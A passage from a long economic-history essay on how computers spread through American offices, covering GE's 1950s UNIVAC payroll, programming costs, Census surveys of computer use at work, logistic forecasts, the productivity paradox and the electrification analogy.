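Other indexes give different rates. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) reports that early studies found prices falling 15% to 30% a year, and recent ones 25% to 45%. Over the 26 years from 1957 to 1983, a steady fall of 15% a year would cut prices about 68-fold, and one of 30% more than 10,000-fold. The 223-fold figure is therefore a reasonable central estimate for large computers, but not a precise measurement.

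A hedonic index also misses improvements that are hard to measure. Greenstein points out that computers became more reliable and cheaper to service, and that better programming languages spread, though none of this appears in a machine's speed or memory. The index probably understates the gain for buyers who valued these changes. It also leaves out the wages of the people who ran the machines, which did not fall with the price of hardware.

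The index fell about 25-fold between 1960 and 1975, so the computing performance of a 1401, which cost $2,500 a month in 1960, would have cost about $98 a month in 1975. That was well under a third of a clerk's monthly pay in the early 1960s. But mainframe manufacturers were not selling machines that small. The Butler Cox Foundation found that most users were still spending more on data processing every year even as components became cheaper. Instead of keeping all the savings, they were buying more computing, and much of the extra capacity went into the central room for as long as large machines offered the best value.

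### How much of the growth came from falling prices

The number of computers grew as prices fell, but some of that growth would have happened even at constant prices, as organisations learned what computers could do. In 1967 the economist Gregory Chow tried to separate the two effects using American data for 1954 to 1965. He combined a hedonic price index, which adjusts for quality, with a growth curve in which the stock of computers closes part of the gap to a ceiling each year. In this model the stock can grow for a time without any price cut, and a fall in the quality-adjusted price adds to the growth by raising the ceiling.

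Tam and Hui (1999), in *Price elasticity and the growth of computer spending*, call price a key factor in the growth of spending, but say it was still unclear whether buyers' response to price had stayed constant over time. They tested this by adding price to existing growth models.

A rough comparison suggests that falling prices explain only part of the early growth in computer spending. On BRL's figures, annual investment in computing equipment rose about tenfold between 1956 and 1961. The quality-adjusted price dropped about 3.4-fold over those years, if prices fell in 1956 at the same rate as over the next four years. Between 1976 and 1982 it dropped by a similar amount, about 3.2-fold, but the combined value of mainframe and minicomputer shipments rose only 2.7-fold, and part of that rise was general inflation. The two spending series are not strictly comparable, but the difference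 is large, and the faster growth came when most customers were getting their first computer.

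## Programmers, procedures and know-how: the limits that cheaper hardware did not remove

Cheaper hardware lowered only part of the cost of using a computer. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, put hardware at a fifth to a quarter of a typical computer centre's budget, citing trade sources from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. On those figures, halving hardware prices would have cut the total budget by only 10% to 12.5%. Much of the rest paid for people to write programs, keep the system running and fit the office's procedures to it. The first companies to buy computers also had to work out how to do all this, because hardly anyone had done it before.

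### General Electric's payroll at Louisville

In the early 1950s General Electric (GE) was building Appliance Park, a factory complex in Louisville, Kentucky, meant as a showcase of automation. In 1952 GE hired the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for $64,000 to study whether a computer could do office work there. The firm recommended a UNIVAC I in June 1953, according to Computerworld's *GE Appliance Park still an IT innovator* (2001). The machine cost $1.2 million and was the first computer an American company bought for business administration.

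In 1954 Roddy Osborn, the GE manager in charge of the project, claimed in the *Harvard Business Review* that the computer would pay for itself by running a payroll for just 5,000 employees, two hours a day, and that any further work would be profit. *The Chromium-Plated Tabulator* (Haigh, 2001), a history of early business computing, calls the article shameless self-promotion. But the people doing the work seem to have believed something similar. Joseph Glickauf, who led Arthur Andersen's team, recalled nearly fifty years later that they had expected to pay 10,000 employees in two hours of computer time.

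By October 1954 the team had a payroll program that worked, but it was far too slow. Glickauf remembered that the first attempt had not finished after 40 hours. Haigh reports that the program had 80,000 instructions and took 36 hours to run, 18 times as long as Glickauf's team had expected. Companies typically ran payroll every week, so this job alone would have filled most of a single-shift working week.

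One reason was that UNIVAC came with no programming tools. Burton Grad, who wrote programs for GE's factory, describes the work in *The First Commercial Computer Application at General Electric* (Grad, 2007). Programmers wrote every instruction in machine code, and multiplying two numbers took three instructions. Each instruction named a number's exact location in memory. If someone added a field to the employee record, the numbers after it moved, and the programmer had to correct every instruction that referred to them.

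The small memory slowed the work further. A payroll program was much too long to fit, so programmers on machines of this generation split the job into dozens of runs. In each run the computer read a tape of records, did one part of the calculation and wrote the results to another tape for the next run. One company that Haigh describes needed 90 runs to produce its weekly paycheques.

GE's pay rules were complicated too, with union wages, piecework, salaries and several pay scales. Clerks had dealt with odd cases as they came up, but a program needed an instruction for each one. Glickauf admitted that his team had not planned for mistakes in the input. Each error stopped the computer, and the staff had to correct the data and run the job again.

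Glickauf offered to redo the program without charge, but GE preferred to pay his firm's costs plus a fee, because it did not want to lose people who now knew where the problems were. The rewrite took seven months of day and night work. By one account the payroll could not handle its full load until late 1956, two years after the first working version and more than three years after Arthur Andersen's recommendation. Sorting the printed paycheques by computer used so much machine time that GE had three clerks do it by hand instead. Several contemporaries told Computerworld that GE dismissed Osborn over the delays.

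The computer seems to have been worthwhile in the end. The Computer History Museum's *Making UNIVAC a Business* calls it a boon once it was fully operational in 1956, and Computerworld credits it with saving millions of dollars, partly by reducing stocks of materials. Neither provides financial accounts to support this, and Computerworld relied partly on the memories of people who worked on the project, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

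Two other projects at GE went much better than the Louisville payroll. Grad wrote production-control programs for the dishwasher department in three months and debugged them in another three, and they were running long before the payroll was. He dates both the computer's delivery and the programs' first use to early 1955, whereas Computerworld puts the delivery in January 1954 and the programs' first productive use near the end of 1955. In 1955 GE also acquired an IBM 702 to run payrolls at its plant in Schenectady, New York. That programming took months rather than years. The 702 was easier to program, and Grad also credits the manager's careful planning. GE had evidently learned from its first failure, although the Schenectady team could not copy the Louisville program because the two machines used different instructions.

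Other organisations had trouble too. Peter Laubach, of a Harvard Business School group that studied company computers, estimated in 1955 that at most a dozen computers were being used for business administration, and that no more than two or three were in full operation. Pennsylvania, one of the first states to pay its employees by computer, rushed its system into use. According to Time, the computer issued wildly wrong cheques and left employees without pay just before Christmas, and the state gave the payroll back to clerks.

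### The shortage of programmers and the cost of programs

Haigh estimates that the United States had no more than a few hundred programmers when companies ordered their first large computers in the early 1950s. In 1957 alone, IBM trained more than 14,000 people as programmers. Most had no more than a high school diploma, according to *Business Week*. The course was short, and IBM told customers that it was easier to teach an accountant to program than to teach a programmer accounting. That claim suited IBM because it reassured buyers that they could manage without experienced staff.

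Training places and practice time on IBM's own computers were also scarce, and IBM gave preference to companies that had already placed an order. This made it hard for a company to write trial programs before deciding whether to buy a computer.

A 1956 guide by the consultant Frank Wallace budgeted four programmers for a large computer installation, along with 11 operators to cover three shifts. At that rate, the 21,600 mainframes of 1965 would have required about 86,000 programmers. Many of those machines were small and needed fewer, but Haigh thinks Wallace's figure was probably much too low even for large installations. The number of programmers in the country therefore had to grow from a few hundred to tens of thousands in little more than a decade.

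Companies also misjudged what programs would cost. Before ordering a computer, most large firms carried out a feasibility study, which compared the rent and other costs with the wages of the clerks they expected to replace. Haigh found that as late as 1956 these studies often treated programming as a one-time expense at the start, when it continued and grew for as long as the company used the computer. The studies' estimates of how long a program would take to run were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten.

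Getting existing records into the computer could be just as expensive. Clerks could not type data straight into the memory of 1950s business computers, so operators punched it onto cards, often twice to catch mistakes. Someone first had to sort out the many errors and inconsistencies in the old paper files. *Business Week* reported that one insurance company spent $12 million preparing its files, while the hardware for a typical installation with one large computer was worth about $2 million. This is probably an extreme case, because insurers have unusually many records. But according to the first textbook on business programming, conversion could take more hours of work than everything else combined.

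The savings on clerks were smaller than buyers had hoped. Feasibility studies often assumed that a computer would replace most of the clerks in the area it took over. Later studies put the potential reduction at zero to 25%, because clerical work involved more judgement than managers had realised. Many firms said they had at least slowed the growth of their clerical staff, a claim that is harder to verify.

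### Paying again for each new model

When a company changed computers in the 1950s, its working programs could lose much of their value because they consisted mostly of instructions for one model. UNIVAC used letters for its operations, such as A for add, whereas the IBM 702 used two-digit numbers, and the two machines organised their memories differently. Even two models from the same maker could be incompatible, so moving to a larger computer often meant rewriting every program.

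This affected whether a computer was worth getting. In 1956 Howard Levin, who wrote a book on office automation, calculated the return using the cost estimates that most experts then accepted. He found that buying a computer made sense if it stayed useful for ten years. If it lasted only five, neither buying nor renting made sense, because the company had too little time to recover what it had spent on programs, training and conversion. Transistorised machines made the whole first generation obsolete by about 1960. The rapid improvement in hardware therefore hurt users in one respect, by shortening the life of the programs they had paid for.

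Programming languages reduced the problem. FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957 for scientific work, and COBOL, which followed for business around 1960, let programmers write in a form closer to algebra or English. A program called a compiler translated this into a particular machine's instructions. A company could keep its COBOL program and translate it again for a new model, although differences between compilers and equipment usually required some changes. Grad thought these languages and their compilers did more than anything else to make programming efficient.

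IBM dealt with the incompatibility in hardware by giving the System/360 computers the same basic set of instructions. Owners of older machines still faced one more change, but IBM offered a feature that let some of the new computers run programs written for the 1401. Many companies used it to keep running their old programs rather than rewrite them.

IBM in turn had to write an operating system, the software that manages a computer's work, for almost the whole family. Fred Brooks, who managed its development, estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. No single customer could have afforded this, but IBM could spread the cost over thousands of them. Users still had to pay for the programs for their own payrolls, stock and accounts.

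### Whether company computers paid

By the 1960s large companies had enough experience with computers for outsiders to ask whether the machines had been good investments. The management consultants McKinsey & Company published two studies of the question. The first, *Getting the Most Out of Your Computer* (1963), compared 27 companies to find out what distinguished successful users from unsuccessful ones, according to Sturt's *Computers for profit* (1968). That distinction implies that owning a computer did not guarantee a return, nearly a decade after GE promised that one would pay for itself in two hours a day. The comparison could suggest what went along with success, but 27 companies were too few to establish how common success was across American business.

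McKinsey's second study, *Unlocking the Computer's Profit Potential* (1968), covered 36 major companies and judged their computer work mainly by its contribution to profit. It found that technical progress was running ahead of expectations, and that most large companies had successfully mechanised the bulk of their routine clerical and accounting work. Companies now had more powerful computers, larger staffs and more ambitious new applications, but fewer of those applications were profitable. McKinsey thought that, from a profit standpoint, all but a few exceptional companies were in real difficulty. Computers and Automation carried the study in April 1969 and summarised it as showing that almost all top managers were having trouble with their computer operations.

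McKinsey blamed senior managers for leaving too much to technical specialists. The specialists did not know the business well enough to choose the most valuable projects, and they lacked the authority to make other departments change how they worked. Other evidence partly supports this conclusion, although McKinsey had a commercial interest in it because it sold advice to senior managers. The consultant Richard Canning reported in 1967 that the computer department usually sat at the fourth or fifth level of the company, where the old punched-card department had been. A manager at that level could speed up the payroll but had little power to reorganise the factory.

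The pattern may also have arisen because the remaining jobs were less suitable for the computers of the time. Companies would naturally have started with jobs such as payroll, which were repetitive and already on punched cards. If the remaining jobs were less suitable, better management would not have solved the problem. Haigh notes that critics of business computing from the 1950s onward tended to fault the way companies used the computer and rarely doubted its promise, and McKinsey's diagnosis fits this tendency. McKinsey's sample of 36 large companies, with no comparable group that did without computers, can't show whether poor management or poor opportunities mattered more.

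### Did firms wait for experts, or did they have to invent for themselves?

Firms that could foresee these difficulties had a reason to wait. Two influential accounts of the delay both place the main obstacle with users, but differ on how much outsiders could do to remove it.

The sociologist Paul Attewell described the first limit in *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning* (1992), drawing on the history of American business computing. Older theories of diffusion concentrated on how people hear about a new technology. Attewell argued that news of the computer spread easily but the know-how to run one did not, because each organisation had to learn much of it by trial and error. Firms therefore put off having their own computer until learning to run one became easier. Service bureaus and consultants made it easier because they saw the same problems at many clients, so a breakdown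 that any one firm would meet only once in several years was routine for them.

If this account is right, firms should first buy computing as a service and bring it in-house later, as machines become simpler and expertise more common. Attewell found that pattern in the history, with service bureaus and consultants serving many customers who were not yet ready to run computers themselves. Arthur Andersen's work on the GE payroll also fits. The firm learned at GE's expense what could go wrong, then spent the following years selling that experience to other companies through a fast-growing consulting division run by Glickauf.

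But falling prices would produce the same order of events. A small firm that used a service bureau in 1962 may not have known how to run a computer, or it may have had too little work to justify renting one at $2,500 a month. As small computers became cheaper, such firms would have moved their work in-house even if they had always known how to run one. Separating the two explanations would require comparing firms that faced the same prices and had similar amounts of work but differed in what they knew.

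The largest companies were also less cautious than the theory suggests. Haigh reports a 1957 survey by the National Office Management Association in which half of the firms with more than 5,000 office workers already had a large computer, and another 14% had ordered their first. They did this when few working examples existed and nobody could say what programming would cost. Of all the firms surveyed, only 0.4% used a large computer, while a third used punched-card machines. Attewell's account fits the smaller firms better than the largest ones, which could afford to learn from expensive mistakes.

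In the second account, much of what users need does not yet exist, so no specialist can simply supply it. Bresnahan and Greenstein use "co-invention" for what users must work out for themselves before a new technology becomes valuable, including programs, procedures and changes to jobs. Other payroll teams could reuse GE's lesson that a program must cope with bad data. But somebody still had to turn GE's piecework rates and union agreements into instructions, and decide what the payroll clerks would do once the computer took over part of their work.

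Bresnahan and Greenstein tested the idea on a later change, the move from mainframes to client/server systems, which began in the late 1980s. In a client/server system, a clerk might enter a new employee's details on a PC, which sent them over a network to another computer, the server, that kept the personnel records. The new systems were supposed to be easier to use, and some people in the industry expected companies to switch quickly.

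The data came from surveys by a market-research firm, Computer Intelligence Infocorp, that covered more than half of the large-scale computer users in the United States. Bresnahan and Greenstein followed individual establishments as they began using client/server systems, moved more work onto them and eventually removed their last mainframe. They then looked for characteristics of each establishment that could represent competing explanations for delay, such as customers being locked in to their mainframe supplier or computer departments obstructing a change that threatened them.

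They concluded that the evidence did not support those explanations, and that co-invention costs were important. Establishments with complex or unusual applications faced higher costs when they moved, and the software tools on the market could not easily reduce those costs. Total mainframe capacity in corporate data centres kept growing into the 1990s, although more slowly, while server capacity grew faster and faster. Companies were adding new systems well before they could do without the old ones.

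The main weakness of this test is that it does not measure the cost of co-invention directly. Establishments with complicated applications may have switched late because those applications were hard to rebuild. But the main reason may instead have been that they had the most to lose by leaving a mainframe that already ran the applications well, or that early servers were not reliable enough for such work.

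The test also concerns experienced users switching from one kind of computer to another, rather than offices getting their first. This makes the result more informative in one way, because a general lack of know-how is unlikely to explain why organisations that already had programmers, computer budgets and often decades of practice took years to switch. A firm installing its first computer in the 1950s had to do its own co-invention without those advantages.

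## When office workers got computers

By the late 1960s computers did most of the payroll, billing and other routine accounting at large American companies, but most of their office staff never used one. Direct use, in which a worker types at a computer and gets an answer, reached most office workers about twenty years later.

### From the keypunch to the PC

Among office workers in the 1950s, keypunch operators came closest to using a computer directly. They spent the day typing figures from paper forms onto cards, but somebody else fed the cards to the computer, and the operators never saw the results.

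Terminals let office staff use computers directly. Airline reservation clerks began using them in the 1960s, and clerks in banks and insurance companies followed. As minicomputers spread, more departments had a machine to connect terminals to. But many clerks could use only the few functions that the computer department had set up for them.

Typists got computers by a different route. IBM's Magnetic Tape Selectric Typewriter of 1964 recorded each keystroke on tape, so a typist could correct a few words and have the machine retype the letter. By the late 1970s, companies such as Wang Laboratories were selling word processors with screens. These machines had computers inside, but offices bought them just for word processing and thought of them mainly as better typewriters.

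The spreadsheet gave managers and accountants a reason to want their own computer. VisiCalc, released for the Apple II in 1979, displayed a grid in which each cell held a number, a label or a formula. If one cell held a price and another a quantity, a third could multiply them, and changing the price would immediately update every total that depended on it. On paper, someone had to redo those sums. On a mainframe, a manager usually had to ask the computer department for a program. The spreadsheet let people who knew the business write small programs themselves.

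The most basic IBM PC, released in August 1981, cost $1,565 without a screen or disk drive. That was less than one month's rent for a basic IBM 1401 twenty years earlier, even before allowing for inflation. Lotus 1-2-3, a faster spreadsheet written for the IBM PC, followed in 1983. Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, cites an estimate by the economists Ernst Berndt and Zvi Griliches that the quality-adjusted price of new microcomputers fell by 28% a year, after inflation, between 1982 and 1988, or roughly sevenfold in total.

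Sales figures can't show how many of these machines reached offices. Kominski (1988), in *Computer Use in the United States*, wrote that some manufacturers estimated their own sales, but that no total existed for the whole market and nobody knew how many PCs had gone to homes instead of offices. Households were buying many of them. Of the 7 million American households with a computer in October 1984, about 5 million had bought their latest one in 1983 or 1984.

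A workplace survey by Gartner Group, a market-research firm, is more useful. In the figures Krueger reproduces, fewer than 10% of workplaces had a PC in 1984 and more than 35% had one in 1989. Depending on the size of the workplace, 1.5% to 8.5% of white-collar workers had a PC in 1984, and 26% to 40% had one in 1989. Size mattered much less than it had for mainframes. In 1989 the share of white-collar workers with a PC was 38% in workplaces with 20 to 49 employees and 40% in those with a thousand or more.

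### What the government asked workers

The best evidence on direct use comes from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that the American government uses to measure unemployment. The Census Bureau added questions about computers in October 1984 and repeated them in 1989, 1993 and 1997. *Access Denied* (Kominski and Newburger, 1999) reports that 24.6% of employed adults used a computer at work in 1984, 36.8% in 1989, 45.8% in 1993 and 49.8% in 1997.

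In 1984 interviewers asked, "Does [name] directly use a computer at work?", after explaining that they meant hands-on use of computers with typewriter-like keyboards. Kominski says the Bureau chose the word "directly" to discourage people from answering yes if they only benefited from a computer, such as a manager who received a printed listing every day. Since the 1950s computers had processed the work of people who did not use one themselves, and the survey therefore left out nearly all of them.

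Using a terminal counted as using a computer, although the published questions do not mention terminals. Krueger reports that the interviewers' instructions for 1989 covered personal computers, minicomputers and mainframes. The 1997 wording named all three. Office workers normally used a mainframe or minicomputer through a terminal. The Census Bureau's *Computer Use in the United States* describes the 1989 questions as similar to those of 1984, so a clerk at a terminal presumably counted in both years. The wording does not make clear whether a dedicated word processor was a computer, so typists may have differed in their answers.

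The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (2002) reports that 53.5% of workers, or 72.3 million, used a computer at work in September 2001. Interviewers now asked, "Do you use a computer at your main job?", and the figure includes workers aged 16 and 17, whom the earlier percentages left out. The Bureau cited problems of comparability and did not compare the result with the earlier ones. Including the younger workers has little effect. Without any teenagers, the 2001 share would be 55.1%, so the share for workers aged 18 and over must lie between 53.5% and 55.1%.

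Sampling error is also small. Kominski gives a margin of ±0.3 percentage points for 1984, at 90% confidence. Krueger reports 37.4% rather than 36.8% for 1989, apparently because he left out workers over 65, who rarely used computers.

### Which workers passed one half first

The first four columns of figures in the table come from Kominski and Newburger and the last from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

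| Share using a computer at work (%) | 1984 | 1989 | 1993 | 1997 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and professionals | 39.0 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 74.6 | 79.6 |
| Technical, sales and clerical workers | 38.7 | 55.1 | 65.5 | 68.2 | 67.2 |
| Skilled production and repair workers | 10.3 | 15.3 | 23.2 | 25.0 | 29.9 |
| Service workers | 6.2 | 10.2 | 14.7 | 16.4 | 23.3 |
| Operators and labourers | 5.5 | 9.5 | 14.9 | 17.3 | 19.5 |
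| Farming, forestry and fishing workers | 2.7 | 4.4 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 19.1 |
| All workers | 24.6 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 49.8 | 53.5 |

Most office workers belonged to two groups, and in both, the share of workers who used a computer at work passed one half between 1984 and 1989. If the shares rose steadily over those five years, both reached one half around the beginning of 1988. In both 1984 and 1989, the two groups together made up seven-eighths of all the people who used a computer at work.

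Computer use probably passed 50% among clerical workers before it did in their group as a whole, because sales staff lowered the group's average. NCES's *Percent of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers*, a table from the government's education statistics agency, gives 76.7% for clerical workers in 1993 and 48.8% for sales workers. If clerical workers were ahead of the group's average by a similar amount in the 1980s, they passed 50% between late 1984 and early 1986. This estimate is rough because their lead may have been smaller when fewer people used computers.

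Krueger gives a lower figure for white-collar workers in 1989, 48.4%, which would mean that fewer than half used computers by then. His category seems to include service workers such as waiters and cleaners, few of whom did.

PCs cannot account for most office computer use in 1984. About 39% of workers in the two office groups used a computer, but Gartner's figures show that workplaces of every size had PCs for at most 8.5% of their white-collar staff. Unless each PC had four or five users, most of these workers must have used terminals or other shared machines. By 1989, PCs could account for much more of the use. The comparison is approximate because the two surveys define office workers differently, but the gap in 1984 is very wide.

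In 1984, finance was well ahead of other industries. By Kominski's numbers, about 53% of people working in finance, insurance and real estate used a computer, compared with 36% in public administration, 25% in manufacturing, 22% in services, 18% in wholesale and retail trade and 6% in construction. These shares are slightly too low because they count people who did not answer as non-users. By 1989, according to Krueger, the share exceeded 60% in banking, insurance, real estate, communications and public administration, but was still below 15% in construction, agriculture, textiles, lumber and personal services.

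Women were more likely than men to use a computer at work. In 1984, 29.0% of working women and 21.2% of working men did, and by 1989 the shares were 43.0% and 31.6%. Kominski attributes part of the difference to the jobs women held. Technical, sales and clerical work employed 45% of working women and 19% of working men in 1984, and the women in those jobs made up a third of all computer users at work. In finance, where many women were bank tellers or entered data, 60% of women and 44% of men used a computer. A person who used a computer at work in the mid-1980s was therefore at least as likely to be a clerk as a manager.

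### Forecasting from the first two surveys

Suppose a forecaster in 1990 had wanted to predict what share of workers would use computers in 2001. The logistic curve described earlier has a ceiling K, a rate r and a midpoint m. Two surveys determine only two of these numbers, so the forecaster would have to assume the third. The simplest assumption is that every worker will eventually use a computer, which makes K 100%.

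With p as the share of workers, the two surveys give

1984: ln(0.246 / 0.754) = -1.120

1989: ln(0.368 / 0.632) = -0.541

On a logistic curve, the log-odds of the share rise in a straight line. They rose by 0.579 in five years, so r, the rise per year, is 0.579/5, or about 0.116. In October 1989 they stood at -0.541. At that rate they reach zero, where the share is 50%, 0.541/0.116 = 4.7 years later, in the middle of 1994. By 2001 they reach -0.541 + 12 × 0.116 = 0.85, and the predicted share is 1/(1 + exp(-0.85)), or about 70%.

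The actual share was 53.5%, so the forecast was too high by more than 16 percentage points, or about 22 million workers. The changes in the question and the age range are much too small to explain the error.

A curve with a ceiling of 57% passes through the same two points and fits the later surveys very closely:

| Year | Observed (%) | Curve with a 100% ceiling | Curve with a 57% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
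| 1984 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| 1989 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| 1993 | 45.8 | 48.1 | 44.8 |
| 1997 | 49.8 | 59.5 | 50.2 |
| 2001 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 53.4 |

Nobody could have known in 1990 to pick the second curve, because both fit the data available then perfectly. The choice of ceiling also changes how fast computers appear to have spread. With a ceiling of 100%, the growth rate r is 0.116 and use takes about 38 years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. With a ceiling of 57%, r is 0.175 and the same rise takes 25 years. Any estimate of how fast computers spread therefore depends partly on a guess about how many people would ever use them.

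The 1993 survey would have helped. A curve through the first three points has a ceiling of about 64% and predicts 57% for 2001, which is much closer. But the estimated ceiling would have been 57% if the 1993 figure had been one percentage point lower, and about 75% if it had been one point higher. A small change in the wording of a question could shift a survey result by one point.

A straight line would not have done much better than the curve with a 100% ceiling. The NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?* describes steady growth between 1984 and 1993, averaging 2.4% of the workforce a year. Extending the 1984–89 trend at that pace gives about 66% for 2001. But growth slowed to about one percentage point a year after 1993, and nothing in the first two surveys showed that it would.

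The mix of jobs explains why growth slowed where it did. Managers, professionals and technical, sales and clerical workers made up about 60% of employed people in 2001. Most of them already used a computer, and the share among clerical workers had barely risen between 1993 and 1997, from 76.7% to 77.6%. Only about 24% of all other workers used one even in 2001. Further growth had to come mainly from people such as drivers, cooks and builders, whose work rarely involved a keyboard.

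Even 57% was not a permanent ceiling. The share was nearly 57% in the 2003 Current Population Survey, compared with the 54% or so predicted by the curve with that ceiling. Use among service workers had risen from 16.4% in 1997 to 23.3% in 2001, although the change in the survey question may account for some of that increase. A curve that fits nearly twenty years of data can still fail as computers spread to new kinds of work.

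### When computers became ubiquitous in offices

People wrote as if computers were everywhere well before most workers had one. *The Growing Use of Computers*, a 1991 Census Bureau brief, calls them "an established part of the daily lives of many people", based on the 1989 survey, in which nearly one in three Americans aged three and over used a computer. For offices, one half seems too low a threshold for "ubiquitous", since half of office workers would still have no computer. Two-thirds is fairer, though any threshold is partly arbitrary.

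| Measure | When "ubiquitous in offices" becomes fair |
|---|---|
| Routine accounts processed by computer, in large companies | Late 1960s |
| Share of workplaces with a PC | After 1989 |
| Share of office workers using any computer | About 1993 |
| Share of all workers using any computer | Not by 2001 |
| Intensity of use | Not by 1997 |
| Measurable benefit in national productivity | Mid-1990s at the earliest |

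The table omits first use and the installed base because neither shows how many offices or office workers had a computer. The date for workplaces is uncertain because a workplace without a PC could still have had terminals or a minicomputer.

The share of office workers who used a computer reached two-thirds in about 1993, but the date varies by job. Among clerical workers, the share was above three-quarters by then and had probably reached two-thirds around 1990. Among sales workers, it was still only 57.7% in 2001. In finance, computers could probably be called ubiquitous by the end of the 1980s.

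The surveys give only indirect evidence of how heavily people used computers at work, because interviewers did not ask about hours per day. In 1997 they did ask what people used computers for. According to NCES, 57% of users did word processing and 41% used spreadsheets or other analysis programs (60% among executives and managers). Only 44% of users, or about 22% of all workers, used a computer for four or more of the listed kinds of task.

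## Whether the hardware was slow or its effective use was

By 1987 about three in ten American workers used a computer on the job, yet productivity was growing more slowly than it had in the 1950s and 1960s. That July the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this puzzle the productivity paradox.

The table gives annual growth rates for two measures of productivity in American private business outside farming. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it does not rise merely because each worker has more equipment. The rates are based on government estimates reported in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000).

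| Period | Labour productivity (% a year) | Total factor productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–72 | 3.1 | Just under 2 |
| 1972–88 | 1.3 | 0.35 |
| 1988–96 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The productivity slowdown began around 1970, and the fast growth before it owed little to computers. So the slow spread of computers can't explain why growth fell, though it could explain why computers didn't do more to raise it again. Much of the argument over the productivity paradox mixes these two questions, and some explanations answer only one.

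### How old the installed mainframes were

The simplest explanation is that firms kept old computers while the newest ones improved. Greenstein tested it with the annual census of installed mainframes by the International Data Corporation, which covered more than 350 models between 1968 and 1983. He compared best practice, the performance per dollar of new machines, with average practice, that of the machines in use. The diffusion lag is the number of years since best practice stood where average practice stands now:

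if average practice in year t = best practice in year v, then lag = t - v

Greenstein measured both with the Triplett price index, where a lower number means cheaper computing. He gave each installed machine the index value for the year its model first appeared, then averaged the values over all the machines.

In 1983 the average index value was 91.4. Best practice had been 98.6 in 1973 and 80.3 in 1974, so by interpolation it passed 91.4 at about 1973.4, which gives a lag of 9.6 years. The median machine by age had an index value of 34.5. Best practice had reached that value in 1978, a lag of only 5 years.

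| Year | Best practice | Average practice | Lag of the average (years) | Lag of the median machine (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 190.9 | 794.2 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 1974 | 80.3 | 313.0 | 8.2 | 4 |
| 1979 | 29.6 | 186.4 | 10.7 | 7 |
| 1983 | 16.3 | 91.4 | 9.6 | 5 |

The lag of the average machine peaked at 10.7 years, in 1979, 1980 and 1982. The claim in Greenstein's summary that average practice never trailed by more than six or seven years is true only of the median machine.

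The two measures differ because old machines have very high index values. Suppose a firm has nine new 1983 machines, each with a value of 16.3, and one 1965 model with a value of 454.6. The average is about 60, which was the best practice value in 1976. In the 1983 census, about a fifth of the mainframes were models more than ten years old. Greenstein preferred the median for these later years because he thought firms probably used their oldest machines less, but he had no data on how much work each machine did.

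His method also exaggerates the lag in some ways. It dates a machine from the first installation of its model, although most customers installed theirs later, and it leaves out improvements that owners added afterwards.

Even a ten-year lag would not necessarily slow growth. If users always trail the newest machines by ten years, their computing is worse than it could be, but it improves as fast as the newest machines did ten years earlier. Growth suffers only while the lag is getting longer. The lag did lengthen between 1968 and 1983, but average practice still improved about 8.7-fold, compared with about 11.7-fold for best practice. Mainframe owners were getting much better hardware, so their slow productivity growth needs another explanation.

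The study covers only organisations that already had a mainframe. It leaves out minicomputers, PCs and, most importantly, firms with no computer. Including minicomputers and PCs would probably have shortened the lag, since most of them were newer. No diffusion lag can include firms without a computer, because they have no machine whose age can be measured. Greenstein's result therefore rules out slow replacement of mainframes, but it doesn't contradict the evidence that computers took decades to reach most firms and workers.

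He concluded that anyone who blamed slow diffusion for the paradox would have to look at software, learning and organisation instead.

### What factories did with electric motors

The best-known argument of that kind comes from the economic historian Paul David. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990) compares computers with the electrification of American factories, which also took a long time to produce a large gain in productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating stations around 1881, but the gain came in the 1920s.

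*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what factories had to change. In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling on every floor. Belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

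Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the shafts and belts as they were. From the 1890s some adopted group drive, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. A factory with group drive could shut down one department without stopping the others, and typically used 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel for generating electricity was about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so this saving hardly affected the total.

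The larger gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. It required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to cope with its machine's heaviest load. In return, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the rest. Overhead cranes could travel where the shafts had been. New factories could be single-storey and lighter, since the roof no longer had to carry the shafts. An engineer who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Companies pleased with their motors may have been more likely to report, but even half that gain would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

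The table shows how late the gains arrived. The shares are calculated from Atack and Bateman's horsepower figures in *Power in manufacturing*. Devine reproduces the productivity indexes, which are set at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric motors as a share of factory power | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
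| 1919 | 55% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 82% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

The shares depend on how one counts engines that generated electricity inside the factory, and Devine puts the 1929 share at about 78%. On either count, motors went from a twentieth of factory power to more than half while output per hour rose slowly and output per unit of capital fell. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72% and output per unit of capital by 52%.

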